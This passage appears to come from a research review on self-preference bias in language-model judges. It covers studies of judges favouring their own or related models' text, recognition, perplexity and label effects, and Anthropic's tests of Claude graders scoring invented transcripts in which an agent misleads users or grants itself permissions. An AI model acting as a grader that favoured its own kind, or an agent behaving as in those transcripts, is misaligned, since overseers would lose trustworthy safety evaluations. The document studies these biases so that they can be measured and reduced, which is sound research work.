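Every answer in that panel came from a model, so the panel could not show whether models favour model-written text in general. The experiment by Laurito and colleagues can, because a person always wrote one of the two texts. In the version published in 2025, five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B) each wrote texts and chose between texts. Besides the products and scientific abstracts, this version covers plot summaries of 250 films.

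| Text | Writer | Chosen by people over the human text | Chosen by models over the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures come from only 13 people, six for each kind of text, and the one for products changed from 28% in the earlier version of the study to 36%. Even so, only a large error would close the 53-point gap for products.

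Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to ask whether each model also had an extra preference for its own text. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and disclosed that the answer bears on that business. The analysis uses counts that Laurito and colleagues made public, so others can check it.

Żatuchin rebuilt the three five-by-five tables from 21,828 valid choices and compared the average of the diagonal cells, where each model judges its own output, with the average of the rest. Each model appears once on the diagonal as writer and once as judge, so differences in quality and leniency cancel out. On a 100-point scale, the own-model premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films, or 1.9 when pooled.

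To test whether the 1.9-point premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a true premium of about 3.4 points. A large own-model premium is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the data can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points.

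The cells varied about four times as much as they would if each of the thousands of choices were independent, partly because some models behaved erratically. In three runs of one cell, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Ignoring this extra variation would have made the premium look highly significant. Collecting more choices from the same five models would do little to remove the variation, and Żatuchin calculates that adding models would help more.

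In these data, the preference the models share is much larger than any extra preference a model has for its own output. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. A seller who used GPT-4 to write a product description would have an advantage with all five models.

### Judges that favour and disfavour themselves

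An average close to zero can hide judges with opposite biases. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 open-ended tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To measure a judge's bias, the researchers took how often it chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

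LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, which was 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, which was 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test that required them to pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

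Yang and colleagues' baseline only partly removes general preferences for style, although they describe it as removing them. It compares how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. If all judges liked LongCat's style more than the two scoring models (GPT-5 and Gemini) did, LongCat would seem to favour itself even if it treated its own answers just as the other judges did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's negative result could likewise mean that most judges liked its answers less than the scoring models did. Pombal and colleagues found the same model too lenient towards its own failed programs, so a judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

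In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted first for how generous each judge's scores were and how widely they varied, and then for how well each model's captions did overall. After both adjustments, all 12 models still rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a perfect score to a caption it had written that described a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

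Koyama and colleagues report their results in standard deviations, a measure of spread, so the results do not show how many points a model gains from judging itself. InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. Its ratings of its own captions were therefore far from the other judges' ratings relative to the spread, but if those other ratings were close together, the gap in points could still be small. GPT-4o had one of the lowest values, at 0.55 when the judges were given human captions for comparison and 1.08 when they were not.

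#### Human scores as a yardstick

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference in the scores that models gave, using human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on qualities such as completeness and accuracy. Three trained annotators scored the same answers. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts a judge's score from the human score, with one extra term for the judge's own text and another for text from other models in its family.

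In the illustration, a judge's score rises by 0.8 for each point on the human scale, and its own answers get a bonus of 0.25. If people rate the judge's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. The equation uses the same bonus whether the judge's answers are usually better or worse than the other models' answers.

The real effects were much smaller, at around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B disfavoured itself, mainly because it marked its own answers down for straying from the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A bonus of 0.02 matters because most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet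 was also about 0.02.

Noise in the human scores could inflate these estimates. If the annotators missed part of a real difference in quality, the equation would count that part as self-preference, and strong models such as GPT-4o would look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis after replacing the human scores with scores from models of other families. The pattern stayed much the same, which makes annotator noise a less likely explanation. Neither check would detect a preference shared by people and all the models.

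### Judges and their students

Models from different companies can also resemble each other, because developers often train a new model on text written by another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour their "students", the models trained on their text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the base Mistral 7B model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

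Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the GPT-4o student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two, which is 50%. The preference leakage score averages this excess across the two students, so it would be 20% here if Gemini favoured its own student equally. Like the column comparison, the score compares different judges' verdicts on the same text.

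The score measures how far two judges disagree about the same two students, so one biased judge is enough to make it large. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern. Both large scores involve Gemini, which may mean that only Gemini favoured its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama favour the same kind of text.

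Using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

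The preference was almost as strong after a second generation of training, but it was much weaker between different models from the same developer. It also depended on the training method, with a score of 5.2% when the teachers only chose between existing answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. A model seems to pass on far more of its style by writing the training text than by ranking answers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the judges were responding in large part to these surface features.

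### Why the panels differ

Averages across judges don't show how strongly any single judge favours itself, which is what someone relying on one judge needs to know. Yang and colleagues report 20 differences that average only +1.7 points, although 17 of them are statistically significant. Żatuchin's premium is an average over five models, and could be small because some favoured themselves and others did the opposite.

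The alternative text also matters. A slight preference for one model family can decide between two model-written answers, but when the alternative is human-written, as in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, a general preference for model text has often decided the choice already. A model that chooses GPT-4's product descriptions 95% of the time can't choose its own much more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because models chose model-written abstracts only about 61% of the time, which left plenty of room for self-preference, yet the own-model premium there was slightly negative.

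The tests also differ in whether the texts being compared can disagree. In Laurito and colleagues' product test, both descriptions were based on the same facts. Answers to an open question can differ in substance, so a model may favor its own answer because it agrees with the content. Tan and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions after reading a retrieved passage and one written by a model, and Żatuchin found a self-preference premium of 14.8 points in their table. A passage by the same model would repeat what that model would have answered without it, so the premium may reflect agreement more than a preference for its own prose. The table covers only four models, and closely related models showed a similar preference for each other's passages.

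To be safe, a developer choosing a judge would have to exclude the candidate itself, the rest of its family and any model that wrote text used to train the candidate. Identifying the models that wrote training text is difficult because most developers do not publish their training data. Even a judge unrelated to the candidate may overrate model-written text in general, and detecting that requires human readers.

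## Experiments on recognition and on the stated author

A developer who cannot find an unrelated judge might try to remove the cause of the bias. One proposed cause is self-recognition. If a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own, hiding who wrote each answer should make the judge fairer. Hiding the author would help much less if the judge prefers text that it finds predictable, or answers that it agrees with.

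### Picking out one's own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues proposed the recognition hypothesis in 2024 and tested it on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by a person, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs each with a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, with no names attached. In one test it picked the summary it preferred, and in the other it tried to identify the one it had written.

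The score is the probability the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell the summaries apart or had no preference.

| Model and collection | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.481 | 0.431 |
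| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to chance, and did best when the alternative was a human summary. GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. The researchers had expected Llama 2's to be easier to distinguish because it is less similar to GPT-4.

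Recognition was much harder without a second summary for comparison. When the models saw one summary and had to say whether they had written it, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart at all, and it rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of the author. This fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that self-preference is stronger when a judge sees two answers side by side.

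The scores do not show whether recognition causes preference or preference causes the apparent recognition. A model that cannot identify its own summary might answer the recognition question by picking the one it prefers, and the two scores would then be correlated.

### Training a model to recognize itself

To find out whether better recognition leads to stronger preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on the recognition question. They trained the models on 500 articles from one collection, then tested them on the remaining 500 and on the other collection. The training included no questions about which summary was better, but GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries rose as its recognition improved.

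| Further training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Picking the longer summary, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

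Across the trained models, the relationship between recognition and preference was close to linear. The researchers report that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% recognition after training on 500 examples. Their detailed scores support this for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's average recognition score after the same training was between 0.45 and 0.79. The evidence for a linear relationship therefore comes mostly from GPT-3.5.

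Any further training might change a model's preferences by accident, so the researchers trained control copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which the researchers took as a sign that the training procedure had not created the link.

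The control tasks also allow a simpler explanation, that a model may carry over a learned way of replying from one question to another. The recognition and preference questions both show an article and two summaries and ask for a reply of "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to reply with the number of the longer summary may do so for either question. That would explain why the length and vowel-count copies have nearly equal recognition and preference scores, although neither task involves authorship. Similarly, a copy that has learned to name its own summary may name it again when asked which summary is better. Its preference score would then match its recognition score (0.898 and 0.896) without any change in how it rates its own writing. Training could fix a model's replies so firmly that some copies responded to requests for a summary with only the characters "1" and "2".

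The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that the trained models recognized their summaries because the summaries had become better. When the copies with damaged writing were excluded, judges gave the trained models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 over the original models' summaries, so the training had not improved the writing.

Panickssery and colleagues write that their experiments "can only provide evidence towards the causal hypothesis". They also had no independent judgment of which summaries were better, so they argued indirectly that when two models judged each other's summaries, the scores they gave themselves added up to more than 1, which means both must have favoured their own on at least some of the same pairs.

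Roytburg and colleagues later supplied the missing verdicts by having GPT-5 decide which summary in each pair was worse. With their matched control, GPT-3.5 had a surplus of about −20 points on both collections, similar to the negative result already described for GPT-4. The rerun therefore found no harmful self-preference in the setting where the recognition hypothesis began, though better substitute summaries may explain why the surplus was negative. It covered only the original models, so it does not test the effect of training.

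### Disguising the author

Another approach is to alter the text instead of the model. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model answered 2,086 questions and gave a short reason for each answer. A judge then saw its own answer and another model's, in both orders, and said which was correct. The analysis includes only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

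The stronger judges overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself 73% of the wins when it deserved 66%. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between identifying an answer as its own and choosing it was 0.63.

Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding any word that appeared in the question. All the judges in their main test became more likely to reject their own wrong answers. They repeated this with four more judges.

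| Judge | Recognized its own answer, before and after | Chose the right answer when its own was wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and the judge would be right to mark it down. To check this, the researchers showed the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges' preferences changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, who saw no difference in quality.

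These checks make it likely that the synonyms removed something that matters specifically to the model that wrote the text. It is less clear that the effect comes from recognition. Changing a word also makes the text less predictable to that model, which is the main rival explanation. In the table, recognition fell by only 1 to 3 points, while the judges' accuracy rose by 3 to 7. Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own answers and GPT-oss-20B usually did, yet both favored their own wrong answers a little over 70% of the time. A judge evidently does not have to identify its answer to favor it, though the comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover a wider set of questions than the accuracy figures.

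An experiment with programs points to the same conclusion. The researchers had another model rewrite the judges' code in a different style and kept only versions that produced the same output on the tests. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its wrong programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the correct one 22.7% of the time before the rewriting and 54.5% afterwards. Its bias fell, but its recognition score barely moved, from 13.6% to 14.3%. The sample was small, and other pairs gave mixed results.

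Replacing words with synonyms can also discourage a judge from choosing its own answer when that answer is correct. With those cases included, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3, which had shown the clearest harmful self-preference among the first five judges, had the largest fall, 2.8%.

#### When both answers sound like the judge

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers read as if the judge had written them. Both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. They had expected self-preference to fall further than it did when two words were changed, because paraphrasing should completely remove the differences in style that might cause the bias.

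Their explanation is that the answers still disagreed about the question, so with the style the same, the judge chose the answer whose claim it believed. A model can take the same shortcut on the recognition question by guessing that it wrote the answer it agrees with. Rewording cannot remove this kind of self-preference, and the researchers argue that nothing can remove it completely, because a judge has to rely on its own beliefs to choose a correct answer. A paraphrase may also lose details that made the rival's correct answer convincing, which would lead to the same result.

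The researchers then tested whether judges favor their own writing style over their original answer. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote a reason for the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning, while the two weaker judges became less likely to choose it. The wording therefore sometimes influenced the stronger judges more than their original answer did. Stronger models may also write more persuasive reasons, and persuasiveness was among the factors the researchers did not control.

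Much of the harmful self-preference in this setup may again be poor judgment. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched control to three of the judges on QuALITY, Llama 4 Scout had a surplus of 6.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had surpluses of −6.5 and −7.6 points, so they favoured other models' mistakes over their own. A method that makes such a judge reject its own answers more often may improve its accuracy, but not by correcting favouritism.

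### Steering the judge from inside

Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene more directly. As the model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the model's activations. To build a steering vector, one collects the activations behind two kinds of behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

steering vector = average activations for fair verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

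Adding a multiple of this vector to one layer while the model judges should push it towards fair verdicts. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery had used this kind of steering to control self-recognition in Llama 3 8B. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried it on self-preference.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, and took the majority vote of three models from other families as the correct verdict. Llama's votes fall into undeserved and deserved votes for itself and correct votes for GPT-3.5. A good intervention would reverse the undeserved votes and leave the rest unchanged. They tested both the averaged vector in the formula and an optimized one, which they adjusted step by step to make fair verdicts more probable and biased ones less so.

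| Intervention | Undeserved votes for itself reversed | Deserved votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Further training with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

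The 97% figure is misleading by itself, because the averaged vectors reversed almost every vote that Llama cast for its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. Suppose the model votes for itself 100 times and is right in 60 cases. The averaged vector with hidden authors would correct about 39 of the 40 mistakes but also reverse about 52 of the 60 correct votes, so correct verdicts would fall from 60 to about 47. The vector seems to push the model towards the other summary more than towards the better one.

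DPO corrected only half the undeserved votes, but it kept most of the correct ones and would probably be the better choice in practice. In the same example, it would raise the number of correct verdicts from 60 to about 73. A reminder about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of the undeserved votes.

Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference corresponds at least partly to a simple direction in the model's activations, and that deserved and undeserved self-preference may involve different directions. Their experiment provides little evidence about recognition, because they built the vectors from biased and unbiased verdicts and never asked the model which summary it had written. Position bias also interfered with the signal, even though they discarded pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the summaries.

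### How reliable self-recognition is

Recognition can explain self-preference only in models that recognize their own text, and many seem unable to do so consistently. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which models had to pick out their own ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 was right less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5, whereas on news summaries GPT-4 did better. Later work by Davidson and colleagues and by Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues also found no consistent self-recognition.

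A model might respond to traces of its own style even if it can't identify itself as the author, and asking it directly who wrote the text would miss this. But this weaker form of recognition is hard to distinguish from a simple preference for familiar text. Testing the stronger claim, that the judge works out who wrote the answer and favours it for that reason, requires an experiment that changes the stated author while keeping the text the same.

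### Changing only the name

A judge does not have to recognize a text if the prompt names the author. In a further experiment, Panickssery and colleagues put the source in brackets after each summary and sometimes swapped the two labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with the correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Both models therefore tended to prefer whichever summary was labeled as their own. On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-4 preferred its own summary with either labeling (0.94 and 0.89), and swapping the labels did not change Llama 2's preference on either dataset.

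These labels named the models, so GPT-4 might have favoured text labelled "GPT-4" because of the model's reputation. Saraf and colleagues found in 2025 that the name "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them. In such a test, Claude would appear to favour itself even if every judge gave higher scores to text labelled "Claude".

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the anonymous labels "your own selection" and "another language model". It also removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients, 30 times, from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. No model wrote a story, so judges saw only the selections. The models' choices still differed enough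 that a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

#### Judging without labels

In the first experiment, every model scored all 300 selections three times without labels, from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how well the parts depended on each other and whether the story seemed worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

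After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, self-preference across all ten judges was a statistically significant 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their ratings in each category to two neighbouring scores. Without these two judges, self-preference was 0.003 points.

The lack of a significant average effect did not depend on dropping two judges. When the researchers kept all ten and allowed each to have a different bias, the average effect was again not significant, though the judges differed considerably. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a general blind self-preference, but individual judges may still favour or disfavour themselves.

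That result does not refute the recognition hypothesis. A program could identify the selections about half the time, but the researchers suggest that the clues were too weak for the judges to do so. The result counts more against the idea that models prefer whatever is familiar, because each judge saw choices that matched its own habits. But a model that habitually chooses certain ingredients does not necessarily find their wording predictable.

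#### Judging with true and false labels

For the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test, giving 40 pairs per judge. Each judge then scored every selection under both labels, so half the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score, labelled "your own selection" | Average score, labelled "another language model" |
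|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true author changed it by only 0.02. The judges showed no noticeable tendency to recognize when a label was false. The matching was designed to make the true author's effect small, so the table can't show that authorship never matters, but it isolates the effect of the label.

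All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Comparing these scores with the ones they gave without labels shows that the gap arose in different ways for different judges.

| Judge | Own selections minus others, no labels | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
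| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left its other scores unchanged. GPT-5.5 lowered only its scores for work labelled as another model's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than others in the blind test, but its label effect of 0.65 points was the largest among the ten judges. A test for one bias may therefore fail to detect the other.

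The effect was weaker on longer pieces of writing. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a similar style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was about a third of the effect for story ingredients. The lower feasibility score means that the label does more than make a judge generous. The judge may treat its "own" proposals as more adventurous and therefore harder to carry out.

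Labels do not always have this effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that explicitly telling a model that it had produced an action by itself changed the model's rating of that action very little.

#### Anthropic's test of its own graders

Anthropic often has Claude models grade transcripts of other Claude models in its safety tests. If the grader were too lenient towards them, the company could miss bad behaviour before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and safety, describes a label test for this risk.

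The graders read invented transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The grader scores how safe the behaviour is on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, and the difference between the average scores measures the bias. Anthropic actually generated all the transcripts with a small Claude model that is not among the graders, so that a grader's ability to identify its own work could not affect the result.

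The test has four versions, which differ in whether the instructions remind the grader that it is Claude and whether it may reason before giving a score. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts with the Claude label, especially after the reminder. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points, and Sonnet 4.6 favoured them noticeably in three of the four versions. Anthropic's reported result for Mythos Preview comes from an earlier version of the model, whose bias was below 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

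Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, found no measurable bias for that model in any of the four versions. Opus 4.7 had a small but statistically significant bias, reaching 0.4 points in one version. This agrees fairly well with the experiment on story ingredients, where Opus 4.7 rated selections labelled as its own about 0.3 points higher than those labelled as another model's, on a shorter scale. The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is encouraging, but bias has not fallen with every release, since Opus 4.7 was no less biased than the earlier Opus 4.6.

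An average difference of 0.2 points would not hide a blatantly dangerous transcript, but it could matter for borderline ones, and an average over many clear cases might conceal a larger bias in those borderline cases. The test also measures only the effect of telling the grader who the author is. In real audits, Claude graders read transcripts by Claude models with similar habits of wording and reasoning, and a grader could favour those habits without being told the author. Anthropic names this risk as a reason for the test but deliberately designed the test to exclude it. Measuring it would require comparing grades for real Claude transcripts, both safe and unsafe, with grades for equally safe or unsafe transcripts from other developers' models, with the authors' names removed.

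## Whether judges favour text they find predictable

A judge that can't identify an answer's author may still favour the answer because it reads like something the judge would have written. If so, the judge favours predictable text from any author, and favours its own only because that is the most predictable to it.

### Measuring predictability

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of t tokens, the formula in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) amounts to this:

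perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × sum of ln p(token, given all earlier tokens))

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the four-family panel, Awuni and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token was −0.69 when a judge read text from its own family and −1.38 when it read another family's. The perplexities are therefore e^0.69, or about 2, and e^1.38, or about 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options in its own family's text and four in another family's.

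Perplexity depends on both what a text says and how it says it. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia, and Canberra only 0.2. The wrong answer is more predictable to the model, which would probably also write that answer and favour it when judging. But in an answer of 100 tokens, replacing Sydney with Canberra raises the perplexity only from 2.00 to about 2.03. The perplexity of a long answer therefore mostly reflects its wording, and can be almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

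### The Chatbot Arena votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that predictability causes self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models in those conversations acted as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models from 2023.

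The bias score is how often the judge agrees with the voters when they preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they preferred the other model's answer. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52.

| Answer that people preferred | Pairs | Pairs where GPT-4 agreed | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 1,960 | 1,852 | 0.945 |
| The other model's | 278 | 118 | 0.425 |

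In one of these pairs, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. The voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Mistaken votes could produce a score this high without any bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They will prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, 81 of them correctly. They will prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, but 9 of those votes will be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 and 9 of the 18 votes against it, for a bias score of 0.49. The assumed error rate is realistic, since two such voters would agree 82% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement among their experts.

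By the same arithmetic, an unbiased judge whose own answers usually lose would get a negative score. Three of the open models had negative scores, and they were among the weakest in the collection. Mistaken votes can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-3.5 was a strong model and its score was close to zero. But GPT-4's score of 0.52 doesn't reliably measure how much it favoured itself.

#### Testing the explanation on other models

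For the six open models, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text was to the judge, given the question. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. These four favoured it about as strongly when neither answer was their own. The models' own answers were also more predictable to them, on average, than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

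The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the proposed explanation on the model with the strongest bias. To cover more capable judges, they repeated the analysis with several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all of which favoured predictable text more than people did. But the collection contains no answers by those models, so this result shows a preference for predictable text, not self-preference.

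One of the six open models, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the explanation well. It favoured predictable text more than people did, but its bias score was negative, which means it showed no sign of self-preference. The negative score may come from mistaken votes.

### Predictable to which model?

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* had already reported a related effect, called likelihood bias. It measured the bias by subtracting the human score for each text from the judge's score, then calculating the rank correlation between that gap and the text's likelihood. A correlation of 0 would mean that the gap didn't tend to rise or fall with likelihood, and 1 would mean that it was always larger for a more likely text.

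The texts were either short sentences describing structured data or corrected versions of ungrammatical sentences. The correlations on the two tasks were 0.38 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. For the data descriptions, the bias was strongest for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) and weaker for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). The bias is more worrying for relevance, because a fluent sentence ought to be likely anyway, while likelihood is a poor reason to call a sentence relevant.

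The researchers could not obtain GPT-3.5's probabilities either, so they used Llama 2's instead. The larger correlations therefore show that GPT-3.5 overrated text that was predictable to a different company's model. That could explain why models tend to favour model-written text in general, but not why a judge would prefer its own text to another model's.

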